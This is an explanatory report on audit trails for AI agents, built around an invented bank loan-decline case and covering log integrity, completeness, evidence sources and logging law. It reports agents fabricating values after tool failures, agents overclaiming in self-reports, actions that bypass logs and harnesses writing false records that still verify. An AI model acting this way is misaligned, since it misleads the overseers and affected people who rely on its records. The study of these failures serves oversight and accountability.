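# Audit trails for AI agents: keeping, testing and verifying records that the vendor produces

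## Who records what an AI agent does, and why it matters who does

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that takes actions through tools, such as querying databases, sending messages, moving money or changing records. Banks, hospitals and public bodies get their agents from a vendor, the company that builds or sells the agent or the platform it runs on. The organisation that uses the agent is the deployer. Agents appeal to buyers largely because they can run without anyone watching each step. When somebody disputes an outcome months later, often nobody saw it happen, and people have to rely on a record that the vendor's own software usually wrote. Audit trails for agents try to make that record reliable enough for an outsider to use.

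*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for agent logs, defines an agent action as any discrete step in a run: a call to a tool, a decision at an approval gate, a handover to another agent, or an outside effect such as a change to a database. It attributes harm to sequences of steps rather than single steps. Reading a credit file is harmless, and declining a loan usually is too. But declining a loan after reading the wrong person's file is a serious error, and only a record that keeps the steps connected and in order will expose it.

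Any stored record of events in a system is a log, but an audit trail has to meet a stricter standard. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines an *audit log* as a chronological record of system activities, and an *audit trail* as a chronological record sufficient to reconstruct and examine the sequence of events. Many logs do not meet the second definition. In an example from *Auditable Agents* (2026), an agent calls a database and the log records the call but not the query or the data that came back, so nobody can recover from the log what the agent requested or received. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, adds that an audit record is evidence for an auditor, a regulator or an incident responder, and that putting a compliance tag on an ordinary log does not turn it into one.

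### A declined loan application

Suppose a bank uses a vendor's agent to screen loan applications. The agent reads each applicant's credit file, checks income with an outside data service, and either declines the application or passes it to a loan officer. It declines one woman's application. Six months later she complains that her income was well above the bank's threshold and asks how the bank reached its decision.

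The case is invented but close to practice. The Paypers' *b1BANK and Covecta deploy agentic AI across banking workflows* describes a US bank putting a vendor's agents into its deposit and loan operations, which was expected to take eight weeks from contract to live use. Bank staff review what those agents produce, but the invented agent declines people on its own. Bank rules may lag behind such tools. PYMNTS's *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026) reports that AI tools now rate business borrowers and draft loan memos at banks that often haven't changed their internal rules.

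When the complaint arrives, several records of the decline may exist. The vendor's software logged the run, and the bank's loan system holds the outcome and the letter. The credit bureau and the income service may each have logged a request. Different parties wrote these records, and that matters more than how detailed any one of them is.

### What each party wants from the record

A log can serve as evidence when someone calls an organisation to account, but accountability also requires a forum with the power to question, judge and require correction, as Shi and DiFranzo (2026) argue in *When Agents Act Unwatched*. They also point out that the evidence people need from an agent depends on their role. The vendor's developers are looking for faults, so they need a record of the full run, including every exception and the state of the system. The bank's operators need warnings while the agent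 is working. A verifier, meaning an auditor, certifier or outside evaluator who checks the vendor's material for others, needs to know where each entry came from, which version of the lending policy applied and what the agent had permission to do.

The applicant needs only the action that concerned her, the authority behind it, the organisation responsible and a route to correction. Giving her the full record of the run could expose sensitive data or the vendor's proprietary methods, but a short summary might omit the step she needs to contest. A regulator also needs to find patterns across cases. A thousand declines that share a failed income check point to a defective system rather than an isolated error, but nobody can find that pattern unless the records are comparable.

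The bank wants a detailed record in a dispute with the vendor, since that is how it would prove that the agent malfunctioned. But it may prefer a less detailed one in a dispute with the applicant, especially if a full record would show that its own staff ignored warnings.

Public documentation suggests that the needs of those who run AI agents come before the needs of users and others affected by them. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 research papers, technical documents and governance sources on agents. Monitoring traces were clearly visible in 37 of them. Only 4 made clear whether the party checking the agent's work was independent, and only 1 clearly showed a way for users or affected people to challenge an action. They chose sources rich in technical detail, and the count would miss controls that companies keep private, so it measures only what outsiders can see.

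### Integrity, completeness and truth

Suppose the vendor hands over its log for the day of the decline. Someone may have altered it, it may have gaps, or its entries may be false. People often use "tamper-proof" as if it covered all three faults, but a check that rules out one doesn't rule out the others.

A log has integrity if nobody has changed, reordered or removed an entry since the system wrote it. It loses integrity if, for example, an employee edits the income figure after the complaint comes in. The usual protection is a hash chain, in which each entry includes a fingerprint of the one before, so that a later edit breaks the chain. But *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) notes that a log keeper can rewrite the whole chain undetected unless another party holds an earlier fingerprint to compare it with.

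A log is complete if it records every relevant action. Zhao and colleagues construct a teaching case in which a firm's agent emails documents to outsiders. The agent's log has valid signatures and an intact hash chain, and it lists three emails with attachments. The mail gateway, which a different team runs, lists four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth by a path that bypassed the log, the log may have dropped an entry, or a person may have used the account. Checking the signed log alone would not have revealed the discrepancy. *HANSARD* (2026), a design for recording agents with later investigations in mind, is based on the same observation that proving nobody altered the existing entries does not prove that none are missing.

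Such gaps occur without any dishonesty. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied the harness, the code that calls tools for a model and records what happened. SWE-agent, a widely used harness for coding agents, accepts only one tool call per turn. When the model sent several at once, the harness rejected the reply, asked for one call, and saved neither the reply nor the rejection. For this or one other reason, replies were missing from the records of 19 of 28 runs with one model. Of 365 unaltered records from five harnesses, 33 would mislead a reader, nearly all of them from SWE-agent. These are coding tools, so the rate is weak evidence about a bank's loan agent. More worryingly, the faulty records looked as orderly as the sound ones.

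A log can also be intact, complete and false. Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to another harness's record of its own activity, then made the harness write false records. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in 14 more it inserted a sentence the model had never produced. The chain verified in all 28 runs because it protects whatever the harness writes, true or false.

In the loan case, the more likely problem is a log that accurately records a false statement by the agent. For example, the income service might fail to respond and the agent might note an income figure anyway. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), agents whose tool had failed asserted a value they did not have, or invented a reason for withholding one, in 10 to 25% of cases, depending on the prompt. The rate depended almost entirely on whether the tool's response openly signalled the failure, and adding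 one sentence to the prompt cut it by an order of magnitude. A vendor that checks for this behaviour can therefore prevent much of it with little effort. Inaccurate self-reports also occur in ordinary use. Tang and colleagues, cited in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), found that such reports made up 22.58% of the misalignment episodes identified in 20,574 coding-agent sessions. An investigator can catch a false statement by comparing it with the tool's response, provided that the log kept that response as well as the agent's summary of it.

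Financial auditors have long used part of this distinction. The international auditing standard ISA 315 separates occurrence, meaning that recorded events happened, from completeness, meaning that every event was recorded. Zhao and colleagues adopt the distinction and show why completeness is much harder to establish from one party's records. In the loan agent example, the vendor claims that every decline followed a completed income check. Two different histories of the same month could produce the same vendor log. In the first, the agent declined 400 people after checking the income of each. In the second, it also declined one more person without a check and logged nothing about it. The claim is true in the first history and false in the second, so the log alone cannot establish it. The bank's loan system could distinguish the two, because in the second history it would have 401 decline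 letters on file instead of 400.

The vendor's claim is easier to disprove than to prove, because one decline that certainly happened and a complete record from the income service showing no matching check are enough to disprove it. If the service has lost its records for that day, nobody can tell whether the check took place, and Zhao and colleagues would have the auditor name the missing record instead of reporting a violation.

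Careful reading does not make up for the lack of a second source. Dai and colleagues had AI models from three companies read the records of agent runs, and the models correctly named the fault the agent had been working on in 74 to 91% of them. Altered records were harder to spot. The model that was best at telling altered copies from clean ones flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the clean ones, while panels of three people, deciding by majority, flagged 37% and 10%. The researchers also audited sixteen agent frameworks, the software kits developers use to build agents, and found that none kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. AI models did that audit by reading source code, and no human annotator checked their judgments on this particular property, although a second company's model agreed on fifteen of the sixteen frameworks and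 gave the other partial credit.

### First-, second- and third-party evidence

Because it matters who writes a record, a buyer needs to sort evidence by its source, and standards bodies have categories for this. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018) gives the international definitions: a first-party assessment comes from the organisation that provides the product, a second-party assessment from someone with a user's interest in it, and a third-party assessment from a body independent of both. The vendor's logs and test results are first-party evidence about the loan agent. If the bank sends its own people to inspect the vendor's systems, it produces second-party evidence. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) gives the supplier audit as the most common example of a second-party assessment. A certifier with no stake in either company produces third-party evidence.

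AI researchers often define second-party and third-party audits differently from standards bodies. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), a survey of the AI auditing field, defines a second-party audit as one done by a contractor and a third-party audit as one done by an auditor who has no contract with the audited company. A consultant hired by the vendor is therefore a second party. ANSI would call the same consultant's work a first-party audit if it served the vendor's own purposes, and a certifier paid by the vendor can still count as a third party under the standards definition. The hiring-software company pymetrics funded an audit of its product and marketed it as a third-party audit, although several of its employees co-authored the resulting study. Researchers protested in an open letter. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) observes that companies also sometimes describe their internal audit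 teams as independent because they have some separation from the product teams. A buyer does better to ask who did the work, who paid and who could have changed the result than to rely on the label.

The standards definitions usefully distinguish the bank's checks from those of the vendor's hired consultants. They need careful use because whether someone is a first or second party depends on the dispute. The bank is a second party when it examines the vendor's agent. When the applicant complains about being declined, the bank is defending its own conduct, and its records are first-party evidence.

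### The vendor knows most and loses most

The vendor starts with more information than any outsider, because it has the full record of the run, the agent's instructions, the model version and the list of known faults. The same material could lose the vendor the contract, support a claim for damages and put off other banks, so the vendor has a conflict of interest even if everyone there is honest. Engineers decide what to log long before any complaint, and each field they leave out saves storage but also removes possible evidence. In *Independent Evaluations* (2024), the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration noted that companies assessing themselves have better access than outsiders but may be more forgiving, and it judged self-assessment unlikely to be enough. It is harder to say how much a buyer should read into a vendor's silence, but the economic theory of selective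 disclosure offers some guidance.

Vendors do have reasons to record honestly. They need to be able to reconstruct an agent's runs to fix it. In a dispute, a good log may show that the agent worked as specified and the bank set the threshold wrongly. Regulated customers also ask for records before they buy. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (2026), a catalogue of design patterns for agents, lists compliance, debugging and trust as the purposes of recording every action, and reduced performance as the drawback.

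These reasons give vendors some incentive to keep good logs, but they don't fully protect the applicant. Debugging requires detailed logs for perhaps a few weeks, and the applicant complains after six months. Legal defense gives a vendor reason to keep logs that would show it was at fault only if it can't tell in advance which logs those will be. Buyers who can't distinguish a complete log from one that merely looks tidy will reward both equally. Requiring full disclosure also has a drawback, according to an industry group, which told NTIA that making companies publish their internal assessments would lead them to examine themselves less thoroughly.

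### Dividing the work between developer and deployer

An international scientific meeting in Singapore in May 2026 produced guidance on who should do what in managing AI agents. Its contributors, from AI companies, governments and universities, included auditability among their ten principles. Authorised parties must be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, both during and after a run. The agent's developer should build logging that captures inputs, tool calls with their parameters, outputs, outcomes and the agent's reasoning, including plans it rejected. The developer should also give users a way to inspect what the agent did for them. The deployer should adapt the logging to its own setting, protect the log against tampering and use it for monitoring and alerts. Where several agents work together, whoever runs the layer that coordinates them must keep their records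 coherent. The guidance is not binding, and legal duties vary by country and sector.

For the loan agent, this makes the vendor responsible for what the log can contain and the bank responsible for what happens to it afterwards. If the vendor never captured the income service's response, no setting at the bank can recover it, so the bank has to raise this before signing the contract. The bank's part is harder when the agent runs on the vendor's platform, because the bank may then be protecting the log with controls that the vendor supplies.

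The split makes no one responsible for keeping a separate record to compare with the log. Zhao and colleagues propose that guidance should ask deployers to name a second writer for every class of consequential action in each deployment, such as a gateway that the agent cannot bypass, and to reconcile the two records routinely. For the loan agent, the credit bureau, the income service and the bank's own loan system are already candidates. At the time of purchase, the bank needs to settle with the credit bureau and the income service whether they log each request in enough detail to match it to an application, and whether the bank could still obtain those entries six months later.

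## Finding out which records the law requires

Before the bank in the loan example asks its vendor for records, it needs to know which ones the law requires someone to keep. Few of the rules mention AI agents. Most apply because of what an agent does, such as judging a person's credit, or which records it handles, such as a patient's file. In US finance, existing duties generally apply whether a person or an AI system did the work, according to a panel of securities lawyers, compliance executives and technology providers reported in PYMNTS's *AI Recordkeeping Raises Compliance Questions for Financial Services Firms* (2026).

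Several of the older rules require an "audit trail", but they use the term only for the history of changes to a stored document, which shows who edited it, when, and what it contained before. An outsider can't reconstruct what happened from that history alone, because it won't reveal a skipped income check or an entry that was false from the start.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates systems by their use. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* explains that an agent is probably "high-risk" if it scores credit applications, filters CVs, decides on healthcare benefits or triages emergency calls. The Act exempts systems that don't materially influence decisions, but an agent that rejects people on its own is very unlikely to qualify, and systems that profile individuals can't use the exemption. Scoring companies' credit falls outside the high-risk category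 because the Act's list covers only the creditworthiness of natural persons.

The Act calls the company that develops a system its "provider". In the loan case, this is the vendor. A bank can become the provider if it puts its own name on the agent or substantially modifies it, and then takes on the vendor's duties as well as its own.

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically over its lifetime. According to the text reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, the logs are meant to help identify situations in which the system may present a risk or has substantially changed, help the vendor monitor it after sale, and help the deployer monitor it in use. The article prescribes no format, and it lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. Those contents include the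 start and end of each use and the people who verified the results. The Act doesn't specify that a loan agent's log must include the income service's response, or even the applicant's identity.

Article 13 requires the vendor's instructions to explain how the deployer can collect, store and interpret the logs. Article 19 requires the vendor to keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and Article 26 requires the same of the deployer. Both periods must suit the system's intended purpose, so a credit agent may need longer than six months, but the Act gives no figure for credit. The applicant in the example complained six months after her decline, so a vendor that deletes logs after six months could have erased the record of her case the week she complained. The vendor must keep the system's technical documentation for ten years, but that documentation describes the agent's design and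 would not show how it handled her application.

According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers that are banks or other financial institutions must keep the logs as part of the documentation that financial-services law already requires, which may mean keeping them longer than other deployers must. A software vendor usually isn't a financial institution, so a bank and its vendor can have different deletion dates for records of the same decision.

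Article 12 doesn't require tamper evidence, so a vendor could meet its wording with an ordinary editable log. Such a log can still have some value as evidence, since courts and auditors routinely weigh imperfect records. A Help Net Security article argues that a log someone could silently alter has no evidential value, but its writer is building a tool that signs agent logs and so has an interest in saying so.

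The Act doesn't require an outsider to check the loan agent's logs before sale. Vendors of credit systems assess their own compliance. After the sale, authorities can request the logs if they give reasons, but only those under the vendor's control.

Records may also need to cover the people who work with the agent. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls aren't enough where people and AI share the work, because many failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody exercised. Article 12's text doesn't go that far, but the Act's separate duty of human oversight supports the argument. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss before 2 Aug* advises deployers that they need to show who the reviewer was, what authority that person had, what should have triggered an intervention and what happened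 when the system went wrong, because an organisational chart doesn't prove oversight. When the loan agent passes an application to a loan officer, most of that evidence will come from the bank, since the vendor's software may record only the officer's final click.

### When the EU duties begin

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the start of these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act. The National Law Review confirms that credit assessment is among them. High-risk AI in products already under EU safety law, such as medical devices, has until 2 August 2028. Much of the published guidance still gives the 2026 date. The EU attributed the delay to late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities.

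The amendment also limits how the rules apply to systems already on the market. If a vendor launches its loan agent before 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules will apply only if the agent's design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change, but there is no such deadline for systems sold to private banks. This gives vendors a reason to launch early and describe later changes as minor. That description is harder to defend for an agent, because vendors often replace the underlying model, and a new model can change how the agent behaves even if nothing else changes. A bank buying in 2027 should ask the vendor in writing whether it regards a model replacement as a significant change.

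Once the duties apply, breaches can cost up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. Until then, an EU bank's logging duties come from other laws, mostly on finance and data protection.

### Two draft standards for logging

Two technical standards are meant to supply the detail that Article 12 lacks. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard on AI system logging, and prEN 18229-1 is a European one that builds on it and connects it to the AI Act. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported in June that both were unfinished, with the international text at the final-draft stage and the European one at the enquiry stage, when national bodies comment. The catalogue entry for the European draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), gives a publication date of 30 May 2027, about six months before the credit rules start.

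The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that following a published standard creates a presumption that a product complies with the Act only after the Commission has reviewed the standard against the Act and listed it in the EU's Official Journal. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a temporary measure to save time, which lets AI standards skip the formal vote after a positive enquiry and holds any comments over for the next version. That could produce a logging standard in time, though possibly one with known faults. For now, a vendor that advertises "compliance with EN 18229-1" is referring to a draft, and the draft's cover warns readers not to call it a European Standard.

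The European draft contains ideas that a buyer can use today. Its definition of an event includes an expected change that fails to happen, so a system could be required to log that an income check never ran. The draft also says that if a hazardous situation could cause irreversible harm, the logs must be kept until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. That is a better principle than a flat six months, although people could disagree about whether losing a loan, and perhaps a house purchase with it, is irreversible.

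Its definition of traceability is less helpful to the applicant. The logs must allow an authority or the vendor to verify that the system was working as the version placed on the market and within its intended purpose. An agent could pass that test and still have declined her based on a wrong income figure. The definition doesn't list the bank or the applicant among those who should be able to verify the system. The draft also uses "integrity" to mean both accuracy and completeness, so anyone who uses the word in a contract should specify which meaning they intend.

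ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the version of the international standard put to a vote that November, lists events that should trigger a log entry, including software errors, unusual inputs, possible attacks, user requests and their outcomes, and human interventions. None of its headings names tool calls, which are often the most important events for an agent. Its introduction says developers can't fully know what is worth logging until a system is running. According to VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German engineering association, the draft sets no fixed schema and would have organisations store long term only the logs they need for legal or regulatory purposes. The draft allows outsiders access if they have permission and can store the logs securely and delete them afterwards. Each condition is reasonable, but a vendor could use any of them to slow down an auditor.

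### Banks and lenders

Several lending rules already apply to the loan agent, whatever happens to the AI Act. In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders to keep a consumer's application, the written or recorded information used to evaluate her, and the statement of reasons for 25 months after notifying her of the decision. For most business credit, the period is 12 months. If the agent relied on a figure from an income service, the rule seems to cover that figure, but it is less clear whether it covers the agent's intermediate reasoning. The lender must keep the records for longer if it learns that it is under investigation or if the applicant sues under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Regulation B doesn't require lenders to make the records tamper-evident or to log checks that the agent failed to make.

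The EU's new consumer credit directive, 2023/2225, applies from 20 November 2026. It covers most consumer loans up to €100,000 and requires lenders to document and keep the information behind a creditworthiness assessment. If the assessment involved automated processing, the consumer can ask for an explanation and for a person to review the decision. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held that data protection law entitles a person refused credit by an automated process to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. The court did not order companies to keep logs, but a bank would probably struggle to explain what its agent did without them. Data protection law also limits retention, because the bank must justify how long it keeps personal data.

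The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) may be the most useful EU rule for getting records from a vendor. Since January 2025, it has regulated financial firms' contracts with technology suppliers. Each contract must provide for the return of the firm's data in an accessible format if the contract ends or the supplier fails. If the service supports a critical or important function, the contract must also give the firm, its appointed auditor and the supervisor rights to access, inspect and audit the supplier. DORA doesn't specify what an agent's log should contain, so a firm could get full access to a log that lacks the entry it needs.

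The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) proposed guidelines on AI risk management in November 2025 that cover AI agents and apply to all financial institutions. Under the guidelines, firms should keep an inventory of their AI uses (including AI bought from third parties), assess how much each use matters, and apply controls throughout its life. MAS guidelines are not binding law, but MAS can consider a firm's failure to follow them when it assesses the firm. Because MAS applies them through supervision, a bank would have to show MAS that its records suit the risk rather than check them against a list of fields.

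### Stockbrokers

US securities law is stricter about how firms store records. Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) Rule 17a-4 applies to broker-dealers, the firms that trade securities for customers or themselves. It wouldn't normally apply to a bank's loan agent, but it would if a broker-dealer used an agent to place trades or write to clients. Broker-dealers must keep the listed records for three or six years, depending on the type, and must keep them easily accessible for the first two years. Business communications and order records must be kept for three years.

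Until 2023 the rule required firms that kept these records electronically to use storage on which nobody could rewrite or erase them. Firms may now instead use a system that keeps a complete, time-stamped history of each record. The history must show every change and deletion, when it happened and, where applicable, who made it, and the firm must be able to recreate the original from it. Either option protects a record once it exists. A firm must keep a client email that an agent sent, but it may not have to keep a record of the agent's decision to ignore a warning before sending it, unless another rule requires one.

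Under the same rule, an outside company that keeps a broker-dealer's records must generally confirm to the SEC that the records belong to the broker-dealer and undertake to hand them over for examination. The broker-dealer remains responsible for its records. Other sectors could usefully copy this arrangement, because it settles in advance who owns the records.

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US broker-dealers, added a chapter on generative AI to its annual oversight report (FINRA, 2025). In announcing it, FINRA listed agents acting without human approval and agents exceeding their authority among the risks. It also warned that multi-step reasoning can make outcomes hard to trace, which Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) interprets as difficulty reconstructing chains of agent actions. InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic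 AI, seeks member firms' feedback* describes a later post in which a senior FINRA official asked firms how they were using agents. As of August 2026, neither FINRA nor the SEC had set retention rules specific to AI, according to the panel that PYMNTS covered. Snell & Wilmer's *FINRA’s 2026 Oversight Report Signals a Supervisory Reckoning for Autonomous AI*, advice from a US law firm, suggests filling the gap with contract clauses on what the agent may do, auditability and the right to monitor the agent in real time.

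### Hospitals

US hospitals must follow section 164.312(b) of the HIPAA Security Rule, which protects electronic health information. This short, very general section requires mechanisms that record and examine activity in systems that contain or use such information. HIPAA is unusual among the rules here because a related provision also requires regular review of the logs.

The rule doesn't specify which fields a log must contain, so a hospital could comply with a log that shows an agent opened a patient's file but not what the agent looked for or did next. It also sets no retention period specifically for logs. HIPAA's six-year period covers policies and the documentation of required activities, and people disagree about whether raw logs count as documentation, so it is safer to keep them for six years. The rule's protection against improper alteration applies to health information, so it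 covers a log only if the log contains some, as an agent's log often will.

A vendor that handles health information for a hospital is the hospital's "business associate" and must itself comply with HIPAA's Security Rule, so it cannot treat logging as an optional premium feature. The hospital must comply too and cannot transfer that duty to the vendor. HIPAA does not require an outside auditor to check either party's logs, but the federal health department can investigate both.

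### Medicines factories

Drug regulators have asked for audit trails for decades, because a falsified batch record can hide a dangerous product. In the United States, 21 CFR Part 11 requires secure, computer-generated, time-stamped audit trails of operator entries and actions that create, modify or delete electronic records. Changes must not obscure previously recorded information. The manufacturer must keep the trail at least as long as the record it belongs to, which for most batch production records means at least a year after the batch expires. It must also let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) review and copy the trail.

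Part 11 dates from 1997 and was written on the assumption that an operator is a person at a keyboard. If an agent changes a batch record through a service account, a manufacturer could argue from the wording that the system made the change, not an operator. That argument would defeat the purpose of the rule, and a manufacturer would be unwise to rely on it. The FDA also announced in 2003 that it would use discretion in enforcing the specific audit-trail requirement, while still expecting trustworthy records under its other manufacturing rules.

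The EU equivalent, Annex 11 to its guide on good manufacturing practice, was weaker in its 2011 version. Under that version, manufacturers were expected to consider, after a risk assessment, building into their systems a record of all relevant changes and deletions, with a documented reason for each, and to review that record regularly. In July 2025 the European Commission published drafts of a stricter Annex 11 and a new Annex 22 on AI for comment. The draft Annex 22 would bar generative AI and large language models from critical manufacturing uses, and allow only models that don't learn during use and give the same output for the same input. Most current agents are built on large language models, so the draft would ban them from critical work however good their logs were. In less critical uses, qualified staff would still be responsible for the output.

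### How liability law changes the incentive to keep logs

Record-keeping rules punish a company for lacking a log, and liability law can also make the missing log count against the company in a dispute. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It gives injured people two advantages that are relevant to logs.

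The first is disclosure. Once a claimant presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence it has. The court must keep the order proportionate and protect trade secrets, but it can require the defendant to compile existing data into a usable form. If the defendant fails to disclose, the court presumes the product was defective.

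Taken alone, this would reward a vendor that never recorded anything, since it would have nothing to disclose. The directive deals with that in two ways. First, a court must presume a defect if the product broke mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. Under the directive's recitals, this includes products that lack logging the law requires. Article 12 should impose such a requirement on high-risk agents, but only from its start date. Second, a court must presume a defect, or a causal link to the damage, if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions, and a good log is one of the few ways to do it.

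Suppose a hospital's agent sends the wrong dose to a pharmacy and a patient is injured. If the vendor's log shows that a nurse entered the dose, the vendor can probably defend itself. If it kept no log, it may have to rebut a presumption without evidence. But if the log would show that the agent invented the dose, the vendor may do better without one, because a presumption is easier to rebut than proof. The directive therefore gives vendors with reliable agents a stronger reason to log than vendors with less reliable ones. Logs can also stay useful for years, because claimants generally have three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible, up to a limit of ten years after the product went on the market, or longer for some injuries that appear late. A log kept for only six months could be deleted before the patient sues.

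The directive probably won't help the woman who lost her loan. It covers death, injury, property damage and loss of data, and under its recitals, purely economic loss or discrimination is not enough on its own for a claim. The proposed AI Liability Directive would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI in other kinds of claim, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025. She would have to rely on credit, data protection and discrimination law instead.

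In US federal courts, by contrast, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a court act if a party loses electronic information that it should have preserved once litigation was foreseeable. The court can tell the jury to assume the lost information was unfavourable to that party only if it finds that the party intended to deprive the other side of it. The rule usually doesn't penalise routine deletion before anyone complains, and it doesn't cover records that were never created. It therefore gives a bank good reason to preserve the agent's logs the day a complaint arrives, but little reason to record more in the first place.

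### The rules applied to the loan agent

The table covers the case where a vendor sells the agent to a bank, which uses it for consumer loans. It includes rules that don't apply in this case, because vendors sometimes advertise compliance with them.

| Rule | Does it reach the loan agent? | Who keeps what | For how long | Tamper evidence or outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | From 2 December 2027, unless the agent was on the market earlier and its design hasn't changed significantly | Vendor and bank each keep the automatic logs they control | At least six months; the bank's copies follow financial-services law | No tamper evidence; vendor assesses itself |
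| EU consumer credit directive | From 20 November 2026, for most consumer loans up to €100,000 | Bank keeps the information behind the assessment | National law decides | Neither, but the consumer can ask for human review |
| DORA | Yes, for the bank's contract with the vendor | Bank secures return of its data, and audit rights if the function is critical or important | Depends on the contract | Bank and supervisor may inspect the vendor |
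| Regulation B (US) | Yes | Bank keeps the application, the information used and the reasons | 25 months after notice of the decision | Neither, though regulators can examine the bank |
| MAS guidelines (Singapore) | Yes, as proposed | Bank documents its AI uses and controls | As suits the risk | Supervision by MAS |
| SEC Rule 17a-4 (US) | No, unless a broker-dealer uses the agent for its regulated business | Broker-dealer keeps the listed records | Three or six years | Unalterable storage or a full change history |
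| HIPAA, Part 11, EU Annexes 11 and 22 | No | – | – | – |
| EU Product Liability Directive | No, if she lost only the loan | – | – | – |

None of the rules that apply to the loan agent plainly requires a tamper-evident log. The strictest storage rule in the table covers stockbrokers. A bank could adopt that standard voluntarily, but doing so would protect the log's integrity without ensuring that the log is complete.

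### Whether a log held by the vendor is enough

Many agents run on the vendor's own platform, so the vendor holds the first copy of the log, and often the only one. The AI Act makes each company responsible for logs "under their control", and a bank could argue that it controls none. The bank would then not have to keep any logs, and the vendor could delete its copy after six months if that period suited the agent's purpose.

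The special rule for financial institutions complicates that argument. It requires them to maintain the logs with their other regulatory documentation, but it doesn't repeat the words about control. It could mean that a bank must obtain the logs from the vendor, or only that the bank must file the logs it already has with that documentation. The second reading fits better with the sentence before it in the Act, but the first would help the applicant far more. The amended Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on applying Article 26, among other articles, and a bank could ask the Commission to settle the question there.

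US securities law allows vendors to store the records under certain conditions, and most of the other rules don't prohibit it. Under Regulation B, the bank must be able to produce the records wherever they are stored, so it bears the legal risk of the vendor's deletion schedule. If the vendor deleted the income figure after a year and an examiner asked for it in month twenty, the bank would have a hard time blaming the vendor.

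None of these rules requires anyone to compare the vendor's log with a record made by somebody else, as Zhao and colleagues propose in their second-writer arrangement. An authority with legal access to the log may still receive only the vendor's account. A bank can partly address this before it signs the contract by requiring the vendor to export each run to storage that the bank controls, setting retention at 25 months or more for US consumer loans, and barring deletion once a complaint arrives. The bank also has to specify what each exported record must contain, because the law largely leaves that to the vendor.

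## Deciding what each record must contain

A bank listing the fields its contract will require could start from what the vendor's software already logs or from what an auditor has to conclude. *Auditable Agents*, the source of the earlier example of a database call logged without its query, takes the second approach. A usable verdict states what the action was, its context, whether it complied with a stated policy, who was responsible, and how well the supporting record is protected against changes. Each part depends on a different property of the record.

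| Property | Auditor's question | Main metric | Companion metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | Share of relevant actions that appear in the record | Average share of the necessary fields kept for each recorded action |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Share of the run's phases that the record covers | Total amount missing, in steps or time |
| Policy checkability | Can anyone decide whether it complied? | Share of policies decidable from the record | Delay between a violation and its detection |
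| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | Share of actions with a full chain of responsibility | Average length of the chain recovered |
| Evidence integrity | Can the auditor trust the evidence? | Four-level scale: none, append-only, hash-chained, signed | Time needed to verify the record |

Suppose declining a loan application involves four actions that the bank's rules cover: reading the credit file, querying the income service, getting a loan officer's review and sending the letter. The vendor's log has entries for all of them except the review, so it covers 3/4 of the actions. The companion metric is the average completeness of the three entries that exist. The income entry should hold the query, the response and the time. If it holds only the time, it scores 1/3, and if the other two entries are complete, the average is about 0.78. This average is fairly high even though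 the log lacks the income figure that the applicant disputes, so the bank should ask for a score for each type of action as well as the average.

Records need context because the same final action can follow very different events. In the paper's example, an agent tries to send an email, a policy check blocks it, the agent rewrites it, and a person approves the new version. If the log holds only the customer query and the sent email, an auditor can't tell whether the agent followed the rules or worked around them. If a phase is missing from the log, an auditor also can't tell whether it never happened or just wasn't recorded. Marking the start and end of each phase might resolve this, but the paper treats it as an open problem.

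Several of these metrics compare the log with what happened, which the log alone can't establish. If a vendor counts only the actions in its own log, it will always find that the log covers 100% of them. The bank can measure coverage only in a test where it already knows every action, or by using another party's records. It must also choose its own pass marks, because the paper gives no guidance on them.

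### When a missing field makes a rule uncheckable

Policy checkability is probably the most useful property for writing a contract. The paper applies it to structural policies, meaning rules that a program can check from recorded fields, such as "this tool requires prior approval". The check can show that the agent complied, that it violated the rule, or that the record is insufficient to decide, which the paper writes as ⊥.

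Let π be a rule, F the set of fields needed to decide it, and S the steps in the run that could supply those fields. Let R(s, L) be the fields about step s that someone can recover from the record L. The paper's proposition is then:

If S is not empty, and some f ∈ F has f ∉ R(s, L) for every s ∈ S, then π(L) = ⊥.

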